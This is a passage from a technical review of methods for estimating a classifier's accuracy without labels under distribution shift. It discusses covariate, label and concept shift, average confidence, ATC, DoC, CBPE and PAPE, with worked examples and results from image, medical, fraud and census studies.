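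1. Suppose that two different relations, P and Q, both fit everything the analyst knows, and that they disagree about some inputs that occur in the new data.
2. Construct a classifier that predicts, for each of those inputs, the class that is less probable under P than under Q.
3. On those inputs the classifier is wrong more often if P is true than if Q is true. On all other inputs it is wrong equally often. Its error rate is therefore higher under P.
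4. The analyst has the same information in both cases and must give the same estimate, which is wrong in at least one of them.

Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore as hard as learning the new task, because someone who could do it for every classifier could pick the best one. P and Q may happen to give one classifier the same accuracy because their differences cancel, but an operator would need a reason to expect that.

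No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. The paper illustrates this with two classes and a single input *x* that follows a bell curve in each class. Let the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and be centred at −1 for negative cases and +1 for positive ones, and let 80% of the reference cases be negative. The best classifier then predicts "positive" when *x* is above 0.69. In the next period, the inputs look like an even mixture of the two curves. This change has two possible explanations.

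Under label shift, half of the cases are positive. The classifier still misses 37.9% of positive cases and raises a false alarm on 4.5% of negative ones, so its error rate is the average of the two, 21.2%. Under covariate shift, high values of *x* have become more common, but a case with a given *x* is as likely to be positive as before. The error rate is 15.1%.

| | Reference data | New data, covariate shift | New data, label shift |
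|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 11.2% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 84.9% | 78.8% |
| Average confidence | 88.8% | 84.9% | 84.9% |

(The paper states that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This is wrong, because of a slip in a sign. They coincide, for example, if the reference classes are equally common and the threshold is midway between the curves. The corollary needs only one case where they differ.)

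Average confidence falls in both cases, but it matches accuracy only under covariate shift. A method designed for label shift has the opposite problem. *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) presents one that estimates how common each class has become and solves linear equations for the cells of the confusion matrix. In the example, the share of positive predictions rises from 16.0% to 33.3%. If the classifier still catches 62.1% of positive cases and wrongly flags 4.5% of negative ones, half of the cases must be positive and the error rate must be 21.2%. That estimate is six percentage points too high if the cause was covariate shift.

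According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), performance estimators commonly assume, as PAPE does, that only the inputs have changed.

### Inputs outside the training range

In real data the inputs usually change along with the labels, and average confidence can then move in either direction. It can rise when new cases lie beyond the range of the training data. Suppose a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, scores loans only by the ratio *r* of debt to income. It was trained on loans with ratios between 1 and 4 and learned that the log-odds of default are 2(*r* − 3). At a ratio of 4, it predicts default with a confidence of 0.88. At a ratio of 6, which is outside the training range, its confidence is 0.998. If lenders give such loans mainly to people with large savings, who rarely default, most of these predictions are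 wrong.

Many neural networks behave in a similar way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within region *l*, the scores of the classes are a linear function of the input, *V*ˡ*x* + *a*ˡ, with one row of the matrix *V*ˡ for each class. The argument has three steps:

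1. Multiply an input *x* by a growing number α, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that region, the score of each class changes at a constant rate. If no two rows of *V*ˡ are identical, then for almost every direction one class has a higher rate than all others.
3. The lead of that class grows without limit, so its probability approaches 1.

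The theorem requires that no region has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output is constant. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after being divided by a constant. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It doesn't establish how far from the data an input must be for confidence to become high. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to training examples, instead become almost evenly divided between the classes far from the data. A decision tree's output, and therefore its confidence, is the same for all values beyond its last split.

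In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite tendency. On eight datasets of images and text, they measured how easily another model could tell new inputs from training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's outputs came to a constant, which for ordinary classifiers was roughly the share of each class in the training data. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs matching the patterns in the network's weights less well, so that the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's built-in constants. The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, while the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues keeps them within a distance of 1 from the origin. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are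 deliberately altered to mislead the network.

On unfamiliar data, a network's predicted probabilities may drift towards the share of each class in its training data. With ten equally common classes, this would move its confidence towards 10%. But if 2% of a lender's borrowers default, it would move the predicted probability of repayment towards 98%, so the network could become more confident on unfamiliar applications.

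When confidence does fall, it may fall less than accuracy. In *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021) trained a network to judge how one sentence relates to another and tested it on a harder set of sentence pairs. Average confidence fell from 88% to 79%, while accuracy fell from 78% to 51%. As they replaced more words with random ones, confidence stopped falling well before accuracy did. They also trained an image network on handwritten digits, and its confidence approached 100% on pure noise.

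### New kinds of case

A new kind of case can have values well within the range of the training data on every input. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that new categories can appear at any time. A classifier has to assign cases from a new category to one of its old classes, so it gets all of them wrong. More often, the new cases belong to an existing class but look like members of another.

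Suppose that 10% of the lender's new loans are of a type that did not exist before, with low payments for the first year. The applications look like those of the safest earlier borrowers, so the classifier predicts repayment with a confidence of 0.95, but 40% of the borrowers default. The other 90% of loans are just like the reference loans. Average confidence is then

0.9 × 0.876 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.883,

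and accuracy is 0.9 × 0.876 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.848. Confidence has risen by 0.7 points while accuracy has fallen by 2.8. If the new loans had looked unusual and received a confidence of 0.6, average confidence would have fallen to 84.8% and matched the true accuracy.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* tested methods of estimating accuracy on image collections in which each class contains several subgroups, only some of which appear in training. In a collection with 17 classes of living things, average confidence differed from true accuracy by an average of 10.5 points on new images of familiar subgroups and 26.1 points on images of unfamiliar ones. For a version of ATC, the errors were 4.2 and 11.4 points. The methods used the same kinds of score in both tests, but the scores were a poorer guide to accuracy on the unfamiliar subgroups.

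### Features that stop predicting

The connection between an input and the label can disappear or change in strength. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, found several examples in records of more than 1.6 million American patients. In 2016, the share of patients recently discharged from a nursing facility who received nursing care within the next three months rose from 16% to 55%. A classifier that still used the old rate for these patients would predict "no nursing care" with 84% confidence but be right 45% of the time. Its overall accuracy would change little, because fewer than 1% of all patients received nursing care.

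The same kind of change can also make confident predictions more accurate. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, stopped paying for inpatient consultations, the share of patients with congestive heart failure who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. A classifier that predicted from the old rate alone would have 92.5% confidence in "no consultation", but after the change it would be right 98.2% of the time.

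Sometimes the only change is in how people record the outcome. Around 2018, laboratories in the same data switched from one formula for estimating kidney function to another. A model trained to predict a low result under the old formula could correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function and still count as wrong, because the laboratory had filed the result under the new formula. Ji and colleagues classify this as label shift, but it is also concept shift, because patients with the same records now had a different chance of the recorded outcome. When they merged the six versions of the outcome into one, the 2017 and 2018 models performed about equally well on the 2018 data. The patients' inputs would not have revealed the switch, so a model's confidence would not have revealed it either.

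When a feature stops predicting the class, whether a classifier's confidence changes depends on what other evidence it uses. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two independent clues each point to the right class 88% of the time. A classifier that uses both is 98% confident when the clues agree and 50% confident when they conflict. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 88%. If the second clue becomes no better than chance, the clues conflict more often, so average confidence falls to 74%, but accuracy falls further, to 69%. A classifier that used only the second clue would still have an average confidence of 88%, while its accuracy would fall to 50%.

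Confidence can also stay high when a feature begins to affect the labels only in the new data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier is optimal for the old data, but in the new data some labels become partly random, depending on the value of a second input. If the classifier ignores that input, its confidence cannot reflect this added randomness. The paper contrasts this with covariate shift, where labels were always uncertain for low values of the second input and such cases become more common. A classifier trained on the old data could have learned to be less confident about these cases, and its average confidence would then fall with its accuracy.

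### Opponents who imitate the accepted class

Suppose a calibrated fraud classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores 10,000 transactions. It gives 9,800 of them a fraud probability of 0.01, and 98 of these are fraudulent. It gives the other 200 a probability of 0.7, and 140 of these are fraudulent. Accuracy and average confidence are both 98.4%.

The people behind the 140 detected frauds then learn to make their transactions look ordinary, and the classifier scores them at 0.01. Nothing else changes. The classifier now flags only 60 transactions, all of them legitimate:

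| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| Share of frauds detected | 59% | 0% |

Average confidence rises because the fraudsters now avoid transactions that score near the threshold, where the classifier is uncertain. An expected confusion matrix would show that something had changed, but it would put the share of frauds detected at about 30%. The operator might also notice that flagged transactions had fallen by 70%, but a drop in fraud could equally explain this.

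If the fraudsters copied only some features of ordinary purchases, their scores might drop to 0.4 rather than 0.01, and average confidence would fall, so a confidence check is more useful when the imitation is poor.

### False alarms

Confidence can also fall while accuracy holds. Suppose a fault in a data feed halves the log-odds behind every score in the five-level example. No score crosses the threshold of 0.5, so every prediction stays the same, and accuracy remains at 87.6% if the loans are otherwise unchanged. But the scores move closer to 0.5, so that, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a confidence of 0.85 becomes 0.70. Average confidence falls to 74.8%, which wrongly suggests that accuracy has dropped by nearly 13 points. A classifier that was calibrated on the reference data gives this false alarm when it becomes underconfident on the new data.

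As Qadeer and colleagues added more noise to pictures, an image network's confidence kept falling after its accuracy had levelled off. A monitor that estimated accuracy from confidence would have reported further losses that had not occurred.

Alarms that monitor the inputs themselves have a worse version of this problem. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues explain that any change in the inputs can be detected with enough data, but show that such changes have no dependable connection with a model's losses. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) also criticises detectors that react to any change in the data, whether or not it affects classification. It proposes margin density as a remedy, describing it as a way to track changes in *p*(*y*|*x*) indirectly, without labels. This can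 work only if a change in *p*(*y*|*x*) happens to come with a change in the inputs near the threshold.

*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) lists margin density among the methods prone to false alarms, because noise is hard to tell from a real change. It proposes requesting true labels to check each alarm. This is practical when an expert can label cases on request, but a lender that defines default over 24 months may have to wait two years to rule out a false alarm.

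### How unkind real shifts are

The impossibility results allow the new labels to be anything. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, reply that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular classifier fail, and they use this to derive an upper limit on the error rate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the old inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. If the critic disagrees on 2% of the old inputs and 20% of the new ones, the error rate has risen by at most 18 points, plus an allowance for sample size, assuming the true labels are no worse for the first classifier than the critic's labels are. In their tests on image datasets, the limit held almost every time. They also found that earlier estimators, including ATC, usually overestimate accuracy,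 and by more as the true accuracy falls.

The limit depends on finding a sufficiently hostile critic, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines how training can fail to produce one. More fundamentally, Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the same rule determines the true labels in both periods, which excludes concept shift. When the inputs have not changed, every critic disagrees with the classifier equally often in both periods, so in the example at the start of this section their limit would be 12.4% plus the allowance for sample size, while the true error rate is 21.4%.

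How common concept shift is seems to depend on the type of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), most shifts in computer vision are changes in the inputs, because people label the same picture consistently. Tabular data often lacks variables that affect the outcome, and when those variables change, the relation between the recorded inputs and the label changes too.

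Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined 169 pairs of census and traffic datasets for which accuracy fell by more than 8 points between training and use. Concept shift was the main cause in 80% of the pairs according to the introduction, or 87% according to a later passage. It was still the most common kind of shift in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version revised in 2025 with eight datasets and 172 pairs.

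These figures count against confidence checks, but they provide little evidence about changes over time. Nearly all the pairs compare places, such as New York and Bogotá, and the 169 include only large losses. The first paper describes only one comparison over time in detail, which predicts public health insurance coverage with data from 2010 and 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of that drop, or about 0.8 points.

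Ji and colleagues provide much broader evidence on the effect of time, though only for gaps of one year. For each of 1,010 combinations of a medical outcome and a year, they compared a model trained on the previous year with one trained on the current year, and tested both on current data. The older model was clearly worse in 9.7% of the combinations, most of them in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. However, in 93.0% of the combinations, the older model was worse for at least one subgroup of patients. They measured how well each model ranked patients by risk, and a model could still rank patients well after becoming badly overconfident.

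Better evidence would come from following many classifiers through consecutive periods, including periods when nothing went wrong, and comparing the change in average confidence with the change in accuracy once the labels arrive. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a way to divide each loss of accuracy into the part due to changed inputs and the part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels, by comparing the two periods on the inputs they share. This helps explain failures, but it can't replace the direct comparison, because confidence sometimes changes under concept shift, as in the example with two clues, and can fail to reflect covariate shift, as with the type A and type B loans.

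One operator's own record is unlikely to be enough to establish whether confidence reliably reveals a serious loss of accuracy. Suppose it fails to do so in one quarter out of 20 on average, independently of other quarters. A lender would still have a 36% chance of going five years without such a failure.

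## Experiments with simulated and induced shifts

A lender who wants to test whether average confidence reveals a loss of accuracy may have to wait years for the market to change and for loan outcomes to be known. Researchers can create a shift immediately by simulating data, corrupting real inputs, or resampling real cases to make some kinds more common. They then know what changed and by how much, already have the labels, and can repeat the test many times.

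In these experiments, the researcher chooses the shift. The results can show that an estimate of accuracy works when images become blurred or hard cases become more common, but not how often a lender's or hospital's data change in that way over several years, or what else changes at the same time.

### Early results on images

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that neural networks tend to assign higher confidence to correct predictions than to wrong ones. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration worsens as inputs become more corrupted. Confidence could therefore still help rank predictions on corrupted images by how likely they are to be correct, while overstating how many are correct.

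Guillory and colleagues measured such errors in 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They tested the networks on six other collections, including video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Accuracy was 23 points lower on these collections, and average confidence differed from the true accuracy by about 9 points. Subtracting the difference of confidences (DoC) from the reference accuracy reduced the error to 7 points. A version of DoC that fits a line to artificially altered images reduced it to 5.

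They also tried methods that compare the images themselves, again with a line fitted to artificial alterations. One uses the Fréchet distance, a measure of the distance between two sets of images. Another measures how easily a second classifier can tell the new images from the old. On other artificial alterations, both did about as well as DoC, with errors of about 4 points. On the six natural collections, the error rose to 11 points for the Fréchet distance and 21 for the second classifier, which was hardly better than assuming that accuracy had not changed. Tests on artificial alterations alone would have made all three methods look about equally good.

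The DoC estimate was still off by 39 points on a collection of photographs that other researchers had picked because a network misclassified them. Accuracy on these photographs was 87 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* reported that average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy two to four times as accurately as earlier methods. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, one version of ATC was off by 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The gap was smaller on microscope images of cells, where ATC was off by 4.5 points and average confidence by 4.8.

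### Simulated confidence scores

Both studies estimated accuracy on thousands of images at a time. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that a monitor usually has to work with hundreds of cases, so they tested batches of 100 and 500 predictions. Their first experiment used only simulated confidence scores, without a classifier or inputs. They drew the scores from a mixture of three Beta distributions, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. One produces mostly high scores, with a mean of 0.95, another produces scores around 0.5, and the third produces scores around 0.05. They then randomly marked each simulated prediction as right with a probability equal to its score, so the scores were calibrated by construction.

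In the original data, 90% of the scores came from the high group, 8% from the middle and 2% from the low. In the shifted data, the shares were 80%, 15% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. Kivimäki and colleagues mixed the two sets in steps of 5%, from entirely original to entirely shifted data, and ran 1,000 trials at each step.

The average-confidence estimates matched the true accuracy on average at every step and for both batch sizes. ATC's estimates had the growing downward bias mentioned earlier and varied more from batch to batch. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave estimates that were too high.

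Even with labels, a 6-point fall in accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance variation in a single batch of 100 examples.

This experiment confirms the arithmetic of average confidence, but it could hardly have favoured another method, because the coin tosses guarantee the one condition that average confidence requires. Similarly, ATC was exactly right in the artificial problem described earlier, where only the share of misleading cases changed, because the design guaranteed the condition that ATC requires. Simulations of this kind show how a method behaves when its assumption holds, but not whether real scores stay calibrated after a shift.

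### Simulated inputs and real classifiers

In their second experiment, Kivimäki and colleagues allowed calibration to fail. They simulated cases with two inputs and a label, and trained seven kinds of classifier on 100,000 of them. In the training data, 80% of the cases came from regions where the label is easy to predict and 20% from regions where it is hard. They calibrated each classifier on 25,000 separate cases with isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores with a rising step function fitted to the outcomes. They then raised the share of hard cases to 40%, 50% and 60%. The probability of each label for a given input stayed the same, so this was pure covariate shift. Each test used 1,000 batches of 500 cases.

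In one version, the best boundary between the classes is a straight line. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points for most classifiers, which makes the test demanding. Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that an estimate's average error should at least be smaller than the change in accuracy. For logistic regression at the largest shift, average confidence met this requirement only after calibration, which reduced its error from 3.9 points to 1.1. ATC was off by more than 6 points with or without calibration. Chance alone produces errors of about 1 point in batches of this size, so smaller differences between methods mean little.

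In the other version, the positive cases lie mostly near a circle. The table gives the results for five of the seven classifiers after calibration. The last three columns are for the largest shift, in percentage points:

| Classifier | Accuracy, no shift | Accuracy, largest shift | Calibration error | Error of average confidence | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 92.0% | 87.0% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
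| Random forest | 90.6% | 84.4% | 4.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.3% | 85.5% | 3.4 | 1.4 | 13.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 80.1% | 51.8% | 16.2 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Logistic regression | 80.1% | 51.8% | 27.2 | 26.8 | 43.9 |

Average confidence would have revealed the loss of accuracy for the first three classifiers, but almost none of it for logistic regression. The share of positive cases rose from 19.9% to 48.2%. At every step, the accuracy of logistic regression and naive Bayes equalled the share of negative cases, so both were evidently predicting "negative" for practically every case. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, which is useless for a circle, and it gave nearly all cases about the same probability. Its uncalibrated average confidence stayed at about 80% while its accuracy fell to 52%. As with the type A and type B loans, but now in a trained classifier, one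 score covered cases with very different chances of being positive, and the mix of those cases changed.

Across all seven classifiers and four mixes of cases, the error of average confidence correlated strongly with the calibration error, at 0.98 with the straight boundary and 0.99 with the circle. The 0.99 depends heavily on the two classifiers that failed, whose errors were far larger than the others'. A strong correlation was to be expected because the error of the estimate cannot exceed the calibration error. It was this strong because large gaps between confidence and accuracy mostly had the same sign, and so did not cancel. For ATC, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.61. Without calibration, the correlation was weaker for average confidence too. For example, naive Bayes had a calibration error of 21.4 points with the circle before the shift, but its average confidence was only 2.1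 points off because the gaps largely cancelled.

### Whether to calibrate first

Calibrating a classifier on reference data before using its confidence should help if the estimate is only as good as the calibration, but the two earlier image studies disagree about whether it does. Guillory and colleagues compared ten ways of estimating accuracy on their natural collections. Only three, all based on differences in confidence or entropy, did better than plain average confidence. Average confidence after temperature scaling was not one of them, so scaling did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse.

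*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* found, by contrast, that temperature scaling reduced the error of average confidence for all 20 combinations of dataset and kind of shift, and by more than half for eight of them. It also reduced the error of the simple version of DoC in every case but one, where the error stayed the same.

Calibration can make the accuracy estimate worse if a classifier is underconfident on its reference data. Suppose it is right on 80% of the reference cases with an average confidence of 75%, and on 65% of the new cases with an average confidence of 68%. Its average confidence on the new data is only 3 points higher than its accuracy. Calibration raises the scores by about 5 points, so the estimate becomes about 73%, which is 8 points too high. For an overconfident classifier, calibration lowers the scores and usually brings the estimate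 closer to the true accuracy.

The networks in the two studies probably differed in this respect. On new photographs and renditions of 200 kinds of object, unscaled average confidence was off by 22 points in the study that favoured scaling. For Guillory and colleagues' networks, it was off by about 9 points on a broadly similar mix of pictures, so scaling had less error to correct. Some of their networks had also been trained on deliberately altered images, which tends to improve calibration. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that such differences explain the disagreement, but neither study reported calibration errors, so nobody can check this from the published results.

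In their own tests, calibrating the classifier first cut the mean error of average confidence from 2.4 to 1.3 points with the straight boundary and from 6.1 to 4.2 with the circle. It did not help classifiers that were already well calibrated, such as XGBoost. Calibration also reduced DoC's error on average, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.9 points for the random forest with the straight boundary and the largest shift.

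Calibration increased ATC's error in almost every test with the circle, and the mean error rose from 8.6 to 12.6 points. In the worst case, logistic regression with no shift, the error rose from 2.0 to 64.6 points. A likely reason is that isotonic regression gives many cases exactly the same score, and ATC needs scores that take many different values. Temperature scaling does not merge scores, so this result does not contradict the improvements that the image study found for ATC.

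### Chest X-rays

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested how well a medical classifier's confidence can estimate performance measures other than accuracy. They trained separate classifiers for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung on each of three public collections of chest X-rays. They tested every classifier on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other two.

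They compared confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which fills in a confusion matrix from the scores, with new versions of DoC and ATC. The new ATC sets separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions and uses the results to fill in the matrix. These were the average errors in percentage points:

| Measure | CBPE, own collection | CBPE, other collections | New ATC, own collection | New ATC, other collections |
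|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Specificity | 9.3 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 2.4 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Recall | 12.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| F1 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Precision | 47.1 | 47.6 | 0.9 | 14.8 |

(Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the classifier correctly clears. AUC measures how well the scores rank patients with the condition above those without it.)

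Flühmann and colleagues conclude that their new methods reliably estimate the measures that matter in a clinic. That is fair for accuracy and specificity, but an estimate of precision that is typically 15 points off would be of little use to a doctor who wants to know how often a positive finding is right. Even without a shift, CBPE was far off on precision, which depends only on the positive predictions, although its estimate of accuracy was only 2.4 points off.

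Calibrating first did not solve this. Ordinary temperature scaling left the calibration error almost unchanged. Using a separate temperature for each class reduced it substantially but did not make CBPE's estimates consistently better. This counts against a rule that a lower calibration error on average means a better estimate, at least for measures other than accuracy.

To control the shift, Flühmann and colleagues then added two white vertical bars to some of the images. In the training data, the bars agreed with the diagnosis 80% of the time, meaning that most images of patients with fluid around the lungs had them and most others did not. The classifier learned to rely on the bars. In the test sets of 1,000 images, the bars agreed with the diagnosis in 0% to 100% of images, and accuracy fell as that share fell. All the estimates fell too, but by less than accuracy did. They were too high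 when the bars had become misleading and too low when the bars agreed more often than in training.

They call this a covariate shift, which is strictly correct only if the rest of the image determines the diagnosis. If it leaves some doubt, the bars are evidence for the diagnosis in the training data but become weaker or misleading evidence later, which is concept shift.

The estimates did worst under label shift. Flühmann and colleagues resampled the test images so that the share of patients with fluid around the lungs ranged from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% originally. The ATC and DoC methods were accurate near 38% and became less accurate as the share moved away from it in either direction. CBPE was accurate only at shares where the classifier was well calibrated. No method worked for both the measures that label shift changes, precision and F1, and those it doesn't, recall and specificity.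 Simple versions of ATC and DoC, which estimate each measure directly, did well on recall and specificity but badly on precision and F1. The versions that fill in a confusion matrix followed precision and F1 better, though still with large errors, and wrongly showed changes in recall and specificity.

### Calibrating each class separately

Calibrating all classes together can hide errors in confidence that a change in the mix of classes then exposes. Suppose that 90% of a classifier's predictions are for common classes, with an average confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 90%. The other 10% are for rare classes, with an average confidence of 52% and an accuracy of 70%. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 88%, so the classifier appears well calibrated. If the share of predictions for rare classes later rises to half, average confidence falls to 72%, but accuracy falls only to 80%.

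Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust a classifier's confidence to match its accuracy separately for each predicted class. They tested this on everyday images in which some classes were a hundred times as common as others, and on photographs of skin lesions from seven sources other than the one used for training. Separate calibration reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 points across several existing methods. An ensemble that averages three methods had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method.

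Other measures were hard to estimate here too. The ensemble's estimates were off by an average of 14.8 points for F1 and 24.1 for precision, compared with 20.6 and 27.3 for the best existing methods. It did better at judging how well networks outline organs and lesions in scans, where the error for F1 fell from 7.1 to 3.4 points in two-dimensional tasks and from 16.1 to 7.7 in three-dimensional ones. Li and colleagues used different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, so a hospital with a new task could not be sure of choosing an equally good combination.

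They designed the tool for acquisition shifts, in which the scanner, the imaging protocol or the site changes but the meaning of the findings does not. For the best results, they advise that the patients come from a similar population and that the label definitions stay the same. Both conditions are hard to guarantee over several years. They describe the method as comparatively robust to changes in how common each class is, but its robustness was limited in one of their tests. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes of everyday images, separate calibration reduced the error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still very large. For severe shifts, they recommend checking the calibration on a small labelled sample.

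### Drift added to card transactions

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, moved this kind of test to fraud detection, using 590,540 online transactions from a period of 182 days. He trained a logistic regression on the first 30 days and divided the rest into five windows. He then altered them in three ways:

- For covariate drift, he added growing amounts of random noise to the transaction amount and two other inputs.
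- For mixed drift, he added noise and also flipped between 3% and 30% of the labels.
- For concept drift, he relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until only 0.2% of transactions counted as fraud, and left the inputs alone.

The monitor in this study produces a composite score of how strongly the available evidence still supports relying on the model. Half of the score's weight depends on the age and number of the labels received. The rest comes from three signals that need no labels: changes in the inputs, changes in the distribution of predicted probabilities, and an uncertainty signal. Only the uncertainty signal uses confidence directly, together with entropy, and it carries a fifth of the total weight. An altered window counted as detected if its composite score was more than 0.05 below the score of the same window without the alteration.

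By this rule, the monitor detected covariate and mixed drift in all five windows. It detected concept drift in none of them, which was inevitable because all three signals depend only on the inputs and the model.

The perfect record on the other two kinds of drift owes little to confidence. In the first window with covariate drift, the composite score fell by 0.098. By the monitor's own weights, the input signal contributed 0.095 of this and the uncertainty signal 0.001. The table gives the uncertainty signal in each window, where 1 means no change from the reference period:

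| Window | Unaltered | Covariate drift | Mixed drift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.593 | 0.607 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.637 | 0.661 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.576 | 0.397 | 0.472 | 0.576 |

The uncertainty signal fell as the noise grew, but an operator can compare it only with earlier periods, not with an unaltered copy of the same window. In the unaltered data, the signal already ranged from 0.576 to 0.722. Covariate or mixed drift took it outside that range only in the fifth window, after the noise had grown to at least one and a half times the normal spread of the inputs.

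Whether the monitor detected a change also depended little on how much the change harmed the model. In the first window, the monitor flagged covariate drift even though the model's F1 was almost the same with the noise (0.179) as without it (0.178). By the fifth window, F1 was 0.123 with the noise and 0.142 without it. Under concept drift, F1 was 0.008, but the monitor's score was exactly the same as for the unaltered data.

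## Tests in date order on census records, satellite images and text

Researchers can also test a confidence check on old data whose outcomes are already known, by acting as if they were still at an earlier date:

1. Train a classifier on the earliest period.
2. Set up the monitor on labelled reference data from the next period.
3. Hide the labels of all later cases, and estimate the classifier's accuracy on them from its scores, batch by batch.
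4. Reveal the labels and compare each estimate with the true accuracy.

When a classifier is tested in date order, the later data contain whatever mix of changes really occurred, because nobody chooses the shift. The drawback is that each year provides only one example. A million records from 2017 are enough to measure precisely how well an estimate worked that year, but not how often such estimates fail across years.

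### Two years of American census records

Białek and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on American census records from 2015 to 2018. The classifiers predicted whether a person had a high income, a job, public health insurance, a new address or a long journey to work. Five tasks in each of 50 states made 250 datasets. For each dataset, they trained five classifiers on the 2015 records: a logistic regression, a neural network and three that combine many decision trees. They used the 2016 records as reference data and split the later data, from 2017 and 2018, into chunks of 2,000 records. They dropped combinations of dataset and classifier that had fewer than 6,000 reference records or whose classifier ranked people worse than chance on the reference data. This left 959 combinations, with 36,557 chunks.

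Accuracy varies more from chunk to chunk for some classifiers than for others, so Białek and colleagues measured errors in standard errors instead of percentage points. For each classifier, they drew 2,000 reference records at random, calculated the accuracy, repeated this 500 times and took the standard deviation of the results. One standard error is therefore the typical amount by which a chunk's accuracy varies by chance when nothing has changed. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, it is about 0.9 percentage points, which is the basis for the third column of this table:

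| Method | Average error, in standard errors | Average error at 80% accuracy, in points | Root-mean-square error, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 1.62 | 1.4 | 2.88 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.4 | 2.79 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.0 | 1.80 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 0.9 | 1.40 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.9 | 1.28 |

CBPE's estimate of accuracy is average confidence after calibration on the reference data. PAPE recalibrates for the mix of inputs in each chunk.

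Because of chance, even an estimate equal to a classifier's true underlying accuracy would miss the accuracy of single chunks by about 0.8 standard errors on average. The errors of CBPE and PAPE were not far above that minimum, while the error from assuming no change was twice as large. ATC was hardly better than assuming no change. Two other methods were worse, including one that trains a second classifier on the new data using the first one's predictions as labels, which had an average error of 2.31 standard errors.

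The last column, root-mean-square error, gives more weight to large errors. It would be about 1.25 times the average error if errors followed a bell curve. For the assumption of no change it is 1.8 times the average, so most chunks must have changed little and a few a great deal. Chance contributes about 1 to the mean squared error of every method. Without that contribution, the mean squared error is 7.3 for assuming no change, 2.1 for CBPE and 0.6 for PAPE. By this rough calculation, CBPE removed about 70% of the avoidable squared error and PAPE about 90%.

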